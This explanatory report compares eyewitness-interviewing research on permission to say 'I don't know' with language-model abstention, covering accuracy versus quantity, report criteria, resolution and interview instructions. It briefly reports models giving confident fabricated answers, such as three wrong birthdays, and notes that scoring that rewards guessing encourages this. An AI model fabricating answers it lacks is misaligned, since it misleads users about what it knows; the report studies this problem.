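# Teaching language models to say "I don't know", compared with eyewitness interviewing research

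## The question and how answers are scored

Witnesses to a crime often give an answer when asked for a detail they don't know. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the same. Psychologists and AI developers have arrived at similar remedies. *Achieving Best Evidence*, the official guidance on interviewing witnesses in England and Wales, advises interviewers to explain that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Developers instruct or train their models to abstain, which means declining a question when they lack the answer. The risk is that people and models will also abstain when they would have answered correctly. The question for both is whether permission to abstain reduces fabrication without also suppressing true answers. Fabrication here means a specific false answer from a person or model that lacked the correct one. It does not imply intent to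 deceive, and in language models it is usually called hallucination.

Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, showed students a five-minute video of a burglary and a police chase. About half an hour later, an interviewer told them they could say they did not know, then asked twenty questions. Ten were about plausible details that were not in the video, such as where the robbers said they were going after the robbery. Students without special training invented answers to three of those ten on average.

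Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Why both tend to answer

Asking a question suggests that an answer exists and that the questioner expects to hear it. Scoboria and colleagues note that people sometimes answer questions they do not understand simply because someone has asked, and attribute this to a wish to be helpful or to comply with the interviewer. Others infer that they must have seen what they are being asked about. Interviewers cannot easily prevent this because they rarely know what happened, so they cannot know which of their questions have an answer. An interviewer with a theory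 of the case will ask more questions that have none.

For models, the explanation lies in how developers build them. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers adjust it until its predictions fit a very large body of text well. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Prediction works for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, but fails for birthdays, which don't. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's rate of fabrication should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least a fifth of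 the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors. This result applies to the model after pretraining, before developers try to correct it.

Developers correct it mainly in two ways. In fine-tuning on examples, they continue training the model on a smaller set of questions paired with the answers they want, which can include "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the grades are based on people's judgements of the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Either method can encourage a model to abstain, but most of the tests developers use to choose between models give abstaining no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model never scores lower by guessing.

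### The possible outcomes

An answerable question can end in a right answer, a wrong answer or a withheld one. An unanswerable question has no right answer to give, so its outcomes are a fabricated answer, a "don't know", or a statement that the thing was not there. The untrained students in the burglary experiment produced all six:

| Question | Outcome | Average number out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
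| Answerable | Right answer | 4.60 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 3.26 |
| Answerable | "Don't know" | 2.14 |
| Unanswerable | Fabricated answer | 3.00 |
| Unanswerable | "Don't know" | 3.08 |
| Unanswerable | Said the thing was not there | 3.92 |

A reply that rejects the question's premise is more useful to a detective than a "don't know", because it rules something out. Research on models often ignores this difference. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues sort responses into five classes, compared with the witness researchers' six, and treat rejecting the premise as one form of abstention.

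A test of two recent models shows how much can depend on that choice. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports the answers of a model called Jev to 100 multiple-choice questions about an organ that does not exist. Jev picked a medical answer 52 times, "none of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. The 38 are hard to score because "none of the above" rejects the listed answers without saying that the organ does not exist. "I don't know" was the correct choice for 162 questions in the whole test. Jev chose it for 10.5% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which did better than Jev on the answerable questions, chose it for 8.6%. The testers had not told either model that some questions might have no answer.

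The two fields also define unanswerable questions differently. For a witness, an unanswerable question is about something the witness never saw, while for a model it may be about something fictional, something nobody knows, or something missing from a document the model has to use. It is not always clear whether a question is unanswerable, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes one way to decide. Three analysts independently judged 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. The question about Kalai's birthday is answerable because a correct date exists, so DeepSeek-V3's three dates count as wrong answers.

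### Accuracy and quantity

The standard way to score answers that people are free to withhold comes from two psychologists at the University of Haifa. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separate two measures:

- Accuracy is the share of the answers given that are correct.
- Quantity is the share of all answerable questions that the person answers correctly. A withheld answer lowers it if the answer would have been right.

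In their example, five people were present at an event, and a witness names three of them and stops. Quantity is 60%, since two people are missing from the report, but accuracy is 100%, since everyone the witness named was there. If the witness then names a fourth person, who was absent, accuracy drops to 75% and quantity stays at 60%.

The two measures can differ only under free report, where the person may withhold an answer. Under forced report the person must answer every question, so the number of answers equals the number of questions and the two percentages are the same.

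In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all questions answered correctly, which is quantity in the sense used above. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that o4-mini still scored slightly higher on "accuracy" in the machine learning sense. It was well behind GPT-5-mini on accuracy as psychologists use the word.

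Unanswerable questions need a separate score. Wen and colleagues list a measure called reliable accuracy, which pools the answers to answerable and unanswerable questions and counts every answer to an unanswerable one as an error. A pooled score depends on how many unanswerable questions the experimenter included. The burglary experiment had equal numbers of the two, while the 2023 collection of unanswerable questions came with more than twice as many answerable ones. The rate of fabrication on unanswerable questions does not depend on this mix.

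### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Suppose that three witnesses each face 100 answerable questions, and that each would get 60 right and 40 wrong if forced to answer them all. An interviewer now lets them withhold answers. The numbers are invented:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Accuracy | Quantity | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
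| Forced report | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% | – | – | – |
| Witness A | 54 | 18 | 75% | 54% | 55% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Witness B | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30% | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Witness C | 30 | 20 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Witnesses A and B reach the same accuracy, but A withholds 6 true answers to get there and B withholds 30. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think that permission to say "I don't know" had worked equally well for both.

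The last column gives the withholding ratio, which is the share of wrong answers withheld divided by the share of right answers withheld. At a ratio of 1, as with witness C, withholding is indiscriminate and accuracy does not change. Any ratio above 1 raises accuracy, so a rise in accuracy shows only that the person withheld wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The ratio is this report's own measure and is not standard in either field. It has no finite value when a person withholds no right answers, and someone who rarely withholds answers can have a high ratio while removing hardly any errors, so it supplements quantity and accuracy but cannot replace them.

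The most similar published measure is diagnosticity, which Scoboria and colleagues define as the rate of correct answers to answerable questions divided by the rate of fabricated answers to unanswerable ones. For the untrained students, it is 46% divided by 30%, or about 1.5. It indicates how far one can trust an answer from these students, but not how many correct answers they withheld.

Real data show the same problem as the invented numbers. *Memory as Something That Can Be Counted* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes an experiment in which people answered 60 general-knowledge questions, either by producing a one-word answer or by choosing from a list. Some had to answer every question and others could skip. They earned a reward for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. Among people who could skip, accuracy was about 77% in both versions of the test. The option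 to skip barely changed quantity among people who produced their own answers (47.6% without it and 47.8% with it), but lowered it from 67.0% to 61.5% among those who chose from a list.

These averages give a rough withholding ratio of a little over 5 for the list version, where people withheld about 44% of their wrong answers and 8% of their right ones. In the open-question version, they withheld about 72% of their wrong answers and no measurable share of their right ones. Some of the right answers withheld in the list version may have been lucky guesses, since blind guesses are sometimes right with a list but almost never with an open question.

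Only the forced-report figures show this. Finding out what a withheld answer would have been requires asking the same people, or a comparable group, the same questions with no option to withhold. The students in the burglary experiment said "don't know" to about two of every ten answerable questions, but they took no forced test, so nobody can say how many of those two they would have got right. Model research has the same gap. The survey by Wen and colleagues includes an "over-conservativeness score", which is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. It counts every such abstention as a fault, even when the model would have answered wrongly.

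Dutch medical schools have found an easy way to check whether students who answer "don't know" are withholding knowledge. *The progress test of medicine* describes an exam in which students who chose the "don't know" option also marked the answer they would otherwise have given. The percentage of right answers was lower with the "don't know" option, so some students had known more than they showed. Forcing an answer is even easier with language models, because a tester can ask the same question again in a new session. This check isn't possible with real witnesses, because nobody has a full record of the crime to mark their answers against, and pressing a witness to guess can damage their memory.

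### Comparing a witness with a model

A witness recalls one event, usually seen once. In a laboratory study, the experimenter has a video of the event and knows what it shows. A model that answers from its training draws on text in which a given fact may appear thousands of times, once or never, and outside testers can rarely check which. When the model gets a question wrong, the testers often cannot tell whether the fact was missing from the training text or the model failed to produce it.

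In other tests, the tester gives the model a document and asks only about it. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes errors about real-world facts from errors about a supplied text. The supplied document is closer to the burglary video in one respect, because the tester knows what is in it and can write questions that can't be answered from it. But the model can still read the document when it answers, while the witness has to remember the video, so a detail the model fabricates is an error of reading rather than memory.

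The remedies also differ, because an interviewer can only give a witness instructions and perhaps a few minutes of practice, while a developer can both instruct a model and retrain it on thousands of examples. Experiments with witnesses are therefore more relevant to how instructions affect models than to how training does.

No experiment appears to have given witnesses and language models the same don't-know test. The closest is *ChatGPT in medical school* (Friederichs, Friederichs and März, 2023), which gave ChatGPT 400 questions from a German-language medical progress test, including the "don't know" option that students had. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 65.5% of the 395 scorable questions right, while first-year students averaged 18.0% and sixth-year students 60.7%. These scores measure quantity, and the comparison does not include how often ChatGPT or the students chose "don't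 know", so a first-year student's low score could come from wrong guesses or from "don't know" answers.

The comparison between witnesses and models thus rests on separate experiments, with different questions and different proportions of unanswerable ones. If accuracy is 60% in one experiment and 75% in another, the first may just have had harder questions. A fairer comparison uses the change within each experiment when witnesses or models are allowed to withhold answers.

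## How a person decides whether to answer or withhold

Witnesses A and B in the invented example reached the same accuracy, but B withheld five times as many right answers as A. In 1996 Koriat and Goldsmith proposed a model that explains how the same permission to say "I don't know" can have such different results. It separates what people remember from how well they judge their own memories, and from how sure they need to be before they answer.

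### From question to answer

Suppose an interviewer asks a witness for the colour of a getaway car. The model divides what happens next into four steps:

1. Retrieval: the witness searches memory and arrives at a best candidate, for example "blue". If nothing plausible comes to mind, the best candidate is a wild guess.
2. Monitoring: the witness judges how likely "blue" is to be right. This confidence is a probability between 0 and 1, and a wild guess gets 0.
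3. Control: the witness compares this confidence with a report criterion, which depends on what a right answer would gain and a wrong one would cost.
4. Reporting: the witness says "blue" if the confidence reaches the criterion, and otherwise withholds it.

The model leaves out the possibility of a vaguer answer, such as "dark".

Each step can fail while the others work. A witness may remember very little but know exactly which details to trust, and so give a short, completely accurate report. Another may remember a lot but be unable to tell real details from imagined ones. A third may have well-founded doubts about an answer and give it anyway. Koriat and Goldsmith use the term control sensitivity for how closely people's decisions to report follow their confidence.

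The model assumes that when accuracy matters more, people can screen the answers they have but cannot retrieve better ones. Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments support this assumption. When people took the same test twice, once with and once without the option to skip questions, only about 1% of their answers changed, and the changes were as likely to make an answer worse as better. If people can improve accuracy only by withholding answers, they risk withholding some correct ones too.

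### Where to set the criterion

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how answers are scored. Suppose a right answer gains g points, a wrong answer loses l points, and a withheld answer scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores pg − (1 − p)l on average. This is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l), so a person who wants the most points should answer when their confidence is above that level and withhold when it is below.

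When a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, the best criterion for answering is a 0.5 probability of being right. *No Special K!* (Higham, 2007) used two other penalties with people answering questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American university admissions exam. Some lost 0.25 points for each error and others lost 4. If a right answer earns 1 point, the best criteria are 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and 4/5 = 0.8. On a question with five options, a blind guess under the smaller penalty earns zero points on average, which is why exam boards have used that penalty. A tester can tell a language model about the same kind of penalty.

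Witnesses aren't given a scoring rule, so they have to base their criterion for answering on what they think the interviewer wants. What the interviewer should want also depends on the situation. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, point out that false statements matter a great deal in a serious trial, while detectives early in an investigation may accept some false leads in exchange for more true ones.

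The formula also treats withholding as carrying no penalty, but in an interview it may feel like it does. If saying "I don't know" feels as bad as losing w points, the witness will answer whenever p is greater than (l − w)/(g + l). With g and l both at 1 and w at 0.5, the criterion falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This extra term is not part of the published model, but Goldsmith and Koriat note that implicit pressure to answer can lower a witness's criterion even when the witness is officially allowed to say "don't know". On this account, a don't-know instruction raises the criterion by removing that pressure, without changing the witness's memory or judgement.

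### What a stricter criterion costs

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who would get half the questions right if forced to answer all of them. The person's confidence in an answer could take eleven levels, from 0 to 1, each equally common. The person was also perfectly calibrated, so 20% of the answers with 0.2 confidence were right, 30% of those with 0.3, and so on.

The arithmetic is simpler if confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. With a criterion of c, the person gives the answers whose confidence lies between c and 1. These answers have an average confidence of (1 + c)/2, which is also their accuracy because calibration is perfect. The person answers a share 1 − c of the questions, so quantity is (1 − c) × (1 + c)/2, or (1 − c²)/2.

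| Criterion | Questions answered | Accuracy | Quantity | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced report) | 100% | 50% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 48% | 36% | 4% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 90% | 18% | 96% | 64% | 1.5 |

Raising the criterion from 0 to 0.2 raises accuracy by 10 points and lowers quantity by 2. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 15 points of accuracy but lowers quantity by 10.5, and moving from 0.5 to 0.8 adds another 15 but lowers quantity by 19.5. At a criterion of c, each additional point of accuracy lowers quantity by about 2c points. When the criterion is low, nearly all the answers a person gives up by raising it slightly are wrong, but around 0.8, four out of five are right.

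If a don't-know instruction raised the pressured witness's criterion from 0.25 back to 0.5, accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 75% and quantity would fall from about 47% to 37.5%. The withholding ratio falls steadily down the table even though the person's judgement stays the same, so a low ratio can come from a strict criterion as well as from poor judgement.

People in experiments also give up more quantity for each further gain in accuracy. In the general-knowledge experiment described earlier, first published by Koriat and Goldsmith in 1994, the option to skip raised accuracy by 19 points on average and lowered quantity by only 3. They then offered other people a much stronger incentive, under which a single wrong answer forfeited all winnings. Accuracy was 15 points higher under this incentive, but quantity was 13 points lower. A quarter of the people under the stronger incentive gave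 no wrong answers at all.

### Calibration and resolution

The simulated person was perfectly calibrated, but calibration alone would not have let them improve their accuracy by withholding answers. Suppose someone gets half of all questions right and feels 50% confident about every answer. This person is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. They answer everything if the criterion is 0.5 or below and nothing if it is higher, so no criterion gives an accuracy above 50%.

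A stricter criterion also fails to improve accuracy when a person's confidence varies without any relation to the truth. The person then withholds right and wrong answers alike, as witness C did in the earlier example, which only lowers quantity.

Now suppose the person has a confidence of 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one. Any criterion above 0 then removes all the errors and none of the right answers. Accuracy is 100% and quantity remains at 50%, so there is no longer a trade-off. Most people fall between these extremes, and the better their resolution, the less quantity they must give up for a given gain in accuracy.

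Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that resolution matters more than calibration. Their example is a person whose confidence is 0.41 in every right answer and 0.40 in every wrong one. Resolution is perfect because confidence separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, but calibration is very poor because neither value is close to the actual proportion correct. This person can benefit only by setting the criterion for answering between the two values. With equal gains and losses, someone following the formula would set it at 0.5 and withhold every answer. Resolution therefore limits how good the combination of accuracy and quantity can be, but a person who reasons sensibly about payoffs may not reach that limit if their calibration is poor.

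### Testing the model

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith needed to know what people would answer if they had to, how confident they were, and what they chose to report. In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took the general-knowledge test used in 1994, with questions such as who was the first emperor of Rome. About half wrote their own answers and the others chose from five options. All the students first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and gave the probability that each answer was right. Then they took the test again and could skip questions. Some gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others gained one and lost ten.

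Students judged their answers fairly well. Those who wrote their own answers were 50% confident on average and got 47% right. Koriat and Goldsmith measured resolution, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation called gamma. Gamma is 1 when every right answer gets more confidence than every wrong one and 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness. It averaged .87 for written answers, which means that when a student had different confidence in a right and a wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 93% of the time.

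For answers chosen from a list, gamma was only .68. One reason is lucky guesses. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat suggest another in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*: people who produce their own answer can notice how easily it came to mind, which is a useful sign that it is right, but people choosing from a list can't.

Students followed their confidence very closely when deciding what to report. The gamma correlation between confidence and reporting was .97 for written answers and .93 for the list. A model in which each student gave answers above a single confidence cut-off and withheld those below it correctly predicted 92% of decisions.

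The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is misleading. Thirty students answered 90 questions in their own words, gaining as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one. Thirty questions were ordinary, and thirty were deceptive, meaning that they bring a wrong answer to mind and make it feel right. For example, many people confidently say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, or that Mozart or Beethoven wrote the "Unfinished Symphony", which is by Schubert. The last thirty were so difficult that few people could think of any answer. Koriat and Goldsmith mixed some of these with ordinary questions to make a set that was as hard as the deceptive one but not misleading.

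The table gives the results of both experiments for students who gained and lost equal amounts. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages and are approximate.

| Questions | Right under forced report | Accuracy under free report | Quantity under free report | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, own answers | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 78% | 19% | 4.2 |
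| Experiment 1, list | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 76% | 26% | 3.0 |
| Experiment 2, ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Experiment 2, deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 68% | 36% | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, equally hard but not deceptive | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% | 94% | 23% | 4.1 |

On ordinary questions answered in their own words, students raised their accuracy from 47% to 76% in the first experiment, while quantity fell by 9 points. In the second, accuracy rose from 28% to 75% and quantity fell by 6 points. In both experiments, students withheld wrong answers at roughly four times the rate of right ones.

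The ratios for the first experiment are probably too low, because the forced-report figures include the students who faced the tenfold penalty, and these students happened to know more. When Goldsmith and Koriat later adjusted for this difference, the loss in quantity for students who wrote their own answers fell from 9 points to about 6. The adjustment raises the withholding ratio for these students to about 6 and the ratio for the list to about 4.

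The tenfold penalty made students more careful. After the same adjustment, their accuracy was 89% and their quantity 39%, compared with 81% and 45% under equal gains and losses. This trade-off is better than the simulation would predict for such strict criteria, probably because real confidence is not spread evenly. When students wrote their own answers, 58% of their ratings fell into the highest or lowest category, which left fewer answers in between to withhold.

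### When confidence misleads

The option to withhold was nearly useless on deceptive questions. Resolution fell from .90 on the ordinary questions to .26, and being able to withhold answers raised students' accuracy only from 12% to 21%. They needed 50% accuracy to break even, so they could have earned more by skipping every deceptive question.

Difficulty does not explain this, because the same students raised their accuracy from 11% to 63% and lost fewer right answers on equally hard questions that were not deceptive. They used about the same criterion for both kinds of question, which suggests that they did not notice that their confidence had become unreliable. Their average confidence was also almost the same, at 32% for the deceptive questions and 31% for the ordinary ones.

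A witness's confidence can mislead in a similar way. Goldsmith and Koriat cite experiments from 1993 in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions before a test. Those answers then came to mind more easily, and people became more confident in them, right or wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith cite another study in which false information given after an event led witnesses to report with high confidence that they had seen three perpetrators instead of two. The model predicts that permission to say "I don't know" will prevent few such errors, because the witness sees no reason to use it.

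Withholding doubtful answers would lower both accuracy and quantity if people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat presume that such cases are rare.

### Do people choose a sensible criterion?

Students in the first experiment adjusted their criterion to the payoffs, but by less than they should have. The formula gives a criterion of 0.5 for equal gains and losses and 0.91 for the tenfold penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students used 0.61 and 0.84. They took the highest value that fit each student's decisions, so the true criteria may have been somewhat lower.

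Goldsmith and Koriat later took the students who had written their own answers and compared the eight with the best resolution to the eight with the worst. The two groups had done about equally well under forced report. Under the tenfold penalty, the students with good resolution used a criterion of .77, when .63 would have given them the highest score, and they lost 5 points as a result. The students with poor resolution used a criterion of .57, when they would have done best by answering only if completely certain, and they lost 29 points. This suggests that people who are bad at judging their answers may also fail to adjust for this, although the groups are too small to be sure.

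Other research finds that people withhold too many answers. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, gave 24 students three tests of true-or-false questions, in which each right answer gained a point and each wrong answer lost one. As in the Dutch medical exam, students answered even when they did not want the answer to count. They marked each answer "go for points" or "guess", and a guess counted as withheld. The researchers calculated how many answers each student should have withheld to get the highest possible score.

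Students withheld 32% of their answers on average, though withholding 12% would have given them the best scores. They withheld about 54% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones. Their scores averaged 43% of the maximum, compared with 45% if every answer had counted. The difference was not statistically significant, so being free to withhold answers had not helped them. When the researchers told them how many answers to withhold, but not which ones, their scores rose to 48%.

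Students did not become less cautious over the three tests, despite receiving this advice after each one. In a later experiment with four-option questions, advice based on one test improved scores on the next, and students were more likely to withhold the right number of answers on a final test they took without help. An earlier classroom study by Higham and Arnold found similar caution in real exams, where psychology students withheld 25% of their answers but should have withheld 10%.

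These students had been warned about penalties and asked to sort their own answers, which may have made them warier than a witness in an ordinary interview. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students who first had to answer every question, even by guessing, later used a stricter criterion for volunteering answers than those who began with free report, mainly on the deceptive questions. Witnesses normally begin with free report, so experiments that start with forced report may overstate how much witnesses would withhold.

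### The signal-detection alternative

Higham accepts that people retrieve an answer, judge it and then decide whether to report it, but he measures the last two steps differently. His method comes from signal detection theory. Wixted explains in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) that the theory covers decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a medical test shows a disease. It separates people's ability to distinguish two states of the world from their readiness to say yes.

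In the usual version of signal detection theory, an experimenter decides which trials contain a signal. In a memory test, for example, the signal is a word from a list the person studied earlier. Higham uses the type-2 version, where the signal is the correctness of the person's own answer. Right and wrong answers both vary in how correct they feel, and their ratings form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for right answers closer to certainty. The person reports any answer that feels more correct than some criterion.

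The hit rate is the share of right answers that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they report. From these two rates one can calculate the distance between the two curves, which measures resolution, and the position of the criterion. One can also calculate the withholding ratio, which is the share of wrong answers withheld divided by the share of right answers withheld.

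Higham argues that his approach shows things that Koriat and Goldsmith's does not. In his 2007 experiments, he collected best guesses to the questions people had skipped and traced how hits and false alarms changed across levels of confidence. The results fitted two bell curves of equal width, which contradicts the assumption behind traditional exam penalties that a student either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Some skipped answers therefore rest on partial knowledge, and withholding them loses information. Arnold and colleagues add that gamma, the measure of resolution that Koriat and Goldsmith used, has statistical weaknesses.

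Goldsmith and Koriat reply that Higham's method should measure confidence but instead assumes it, treating reported answers as held with high confidence and withheld answers as held with low confidence. People who know which of their answers are doubtful but give them anyway will therefore appear unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Higham's measure of the criterion does not distinguish people who report many answers because their criterion is low from those who do so because they are too confident in all their answers. Goldsmith and Koriat also object that the studies using Higham's method did not report accuracy.

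The disagreement makes little practical difference for healthy students, whose decisions follow their confidence very closely, but it matters more for people whose decisions follow it less closely. Goldsmith and Koriat cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which the gamma correlation between confidence and reporting was .83 for people with schizophrenia and .94 for healthy people. Researchers found a similar effect in healthy volunteers who had taken the sedative lorazepam. The distinction also affects what an instruction could achieve, because a reminder that "I don't know" is acceptable might help someone who has doubts and ignores them, but not someone who has no doubts.

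### Older adults

Older witnesses tend to remember less and make more errors than younger ones. Pansky, Goldsmith and colleagues (2009), in *Memory accuracy in old age*, tried to find out which step of the model is responsible. They showed a four-minute slide show about a family whose cat climbs an electricity pole to twenty people aged 62 to 87 and forty young people. Half of the young people counted high and low tones while they watched, so that they would remember about as little as the older group.

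Everyone then answered 30 questions with five options each, rated their confidence, and went through their answers again to decide which to submit. A right answer gained 10 points and a wrong one lost 10.

| | Older adults | Young, distracted | Young, undistracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under forced report | 69% | 68% | 84% |
| Accuracy under free report | 87% | 94% | 98% |
| Gamma between confidence and being right | .81 | .83 | .92 |
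| Gamma between confidence and reporting | .90 | .96 | .99 |
| Points earned | 143 | 138.5 | 209 |

The distracted young people remembered no more than the older adults, but what they chose to report was almost as accurate as the reports of people who had watched without distraction. A witness who took in little can therefore still be reliable. The distracted group's resolution was about the same as the older adults', so poorer resolution in old age may simply result from taking in less.

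The remaining difference was in control. Older adults submitted 19.7 answers on average and the distracted young people submitted 15.9, although both groups were about equally confident, so older adults needed less confidence to submit an answer. Their decisions also followed their confidence less closely, especially among those who did badly on a test of mental flexibility, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for age.

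Under these payoffs, older adults earned about as much with their lower criterion as the distracted young people did with their higher one. The older adults gave more wrong answers but withheld fewer right ones, so withholding lowered their quantity score by 13 points, compared with 19 for the distracted young people. The published averages imply that older adults withheld about 70% of their wrong answers and 18% of their right ones, while the distracted young people withheld nearly 90% and 28%. If each wrong answer had lost 40 points, the same choices would have put the young group well ahead. A don't-know instruction that raised older witnesses' criterion would make their reports more accurate, but they would also leave out some true details that they now give.

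Two earlier studies by Kelley and colleagues found that older people were more overconfident than younger ones and had poorer resolution, but did not differ in control. Both studies used word pairs in which the cue strongly suggested a wrong answer. Pansky and colleagues point to a difference in procedure that may explain the conflicting results. Kelley and colleagues asked for a confidence rating on each item just before people decided whether to report it, which could prompt them to base the decision on the rating. Pansky and colleagues collected all the ratings first and removed them before people chose what to submit.

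## Adult witnesses told they may say "don't know"

A don't-know instruction can improve a witness's report in two ways. It can make the witness more cautious, which in Koriat and Goldsmith's model means a higher report criterion, or it can improve resolution, the witness's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Caution usually loses some true answers. Higham, in *Review of From memory access to memory reports*, an assessment of a doctoral thesis on witness memory, points out that better resolution can raise both accuracy and quantity.

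A rise in accuracy is not enough to tell which of the two has happened. When the pressured witness in the previous section raised their criterion from 0.25 to 0.5, accuracy rose with a withholding ratio of 2.8, even though the witness's judgement had not improved.

Skopicz-Radkiewicz and Niedźwieńska (2019) reviewed attempts to improve recall by making people think about their own memory. They concluded that single experimental manipulations were unlikely to improve people's ability to judge their memories, though more extensive interventions could. Telling witnesses that they may say "I don't know" takes only one sentence, so there is reason to expect it to work mainly by making them more cautious.

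### Encouraging and discouraging "don't know"

The most direct test with adults is Scoboria and Fisico's *Encouraging and clarifying "don't know" responses enhances interview quality* (2013). According to a summary on a Mauritian news site, business.mega.mu's *Encouraging Interviewees To Say “I Don’t Know” Improves Performance* (2013), the researchers showed 78 undergraduates a video of a burglary and police chase, asked them to recall what they had seen, and gave them logic problems for 20 minutes. An interviewer then asked them 24 questions, according to the summary, but Scoboria and colleagues, who later reused the questions and the video in the burglary experiment described earlier, list 20, half of them unanswerable.

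The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The interviewer encouraged one group to say "I don't know" whenever they were unsure, and asked them what they meant each time they said it. The second group was told not to say it unless absolutely necessary. The third group received no instruction about it.

In *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events* (2024), the encouraged students gave fewer wrong answers than the other two groups and just as many right ones. They also said "don't know" more often to both answerable and unanswerable questions. If they withheld more answers but gave as many right ones, the answers they withheld must have been mostly wrong, so the withholding ratio would be very high.

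However, the groups had only about 26 students each, too few to rule out some loss of right answers. In the later experiment with the same questions, individual scores varied so much that groups of this size would usually miss a true loss of half a right answer per ten questions, or about a tenth of the right answers students gave.

The discouraged group and the group without instructions did not differ significantly. Goldsmith and Koriat's idea of implicit pressure to answer would explain this, because students who are told nothing about "I don't know" may already assume that the interviewer does not want to hear it.

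Scoboria and Fisico repeated the experiment with 76 other students, who answered the questions seven days after the video instead of 25 minutes. The results were similar, and the encouraged group again did best. This makes the finding more relevant to police work, where witnesses often give their first full interview days after the crime.

Encouragement and the follow-up question probably had different effects. According to Scoboria and colleagues, encouragement helped students avoid answering unanswerable questions, and asking what a "don't know" meant led them to correctly reject more of these questions.

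*The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation* (Fisico, 2009), a master's thesis supervised by Scoboria, had already studied encouraging and discouraging "don't know" answers. It comes from the same laboratory, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds a second factor, whether students had low or high motivation to be accurate. The instructions changed how often students said "don't know", but their effect on accuracy for answerable questions depended on motivation, possibly because people already determined to avoid errors have fewer doubtful answers left to withhold.

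### What training and a warning add

In both studies by Scoboria, Memon and colleagues, the interviewer told every student that they could say they did not know, so any difference between groups came from something other than this permission.

In the first study, half of 54 students received two to four minutes of training in checking their memories. The interviewer taught them to ask themselves five things before answering:

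- whether they had enough information to answer the question completely
- what pieces of information came to mind
- where each piece came from
- how certain they were of each piece
- what the best answer was.

The question about sources was included because a detail can come from somewhere other than the event, such as a general idea of how burglaries happen. The interviewer demonstrated the method, had the students practise aloud on two easy questions, and gave them a card listing the steps. The interviewer did not mention the steps again after the first two real questions.

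The training might have worked simply by alerting students that some questions had no answer. To test this, the researchers ran a second study with 50 other students. Instead of training, half of them received a one-sentence warning that some questions might not have an answer. The researchers deliberately kept the wording vague, as a real interviewer would have to.

The table gives the average number of responses to ten questions of each kind, followed by two summary measures:

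| | Untrained | Trained | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right answer | 4.60 | 4.43 | 5.25 | 4.79 |
| Answerable: wrong answer | 3.26 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Answerable: "don't know" | 2.14 | 2.84 | 2.04 | 2.69 |
| Unanswerable: fabricated answer | 3.00 | 2.02 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Unanswerable: "don't know" | 3.08 | 3.12 | 1.65 | 2.67 |
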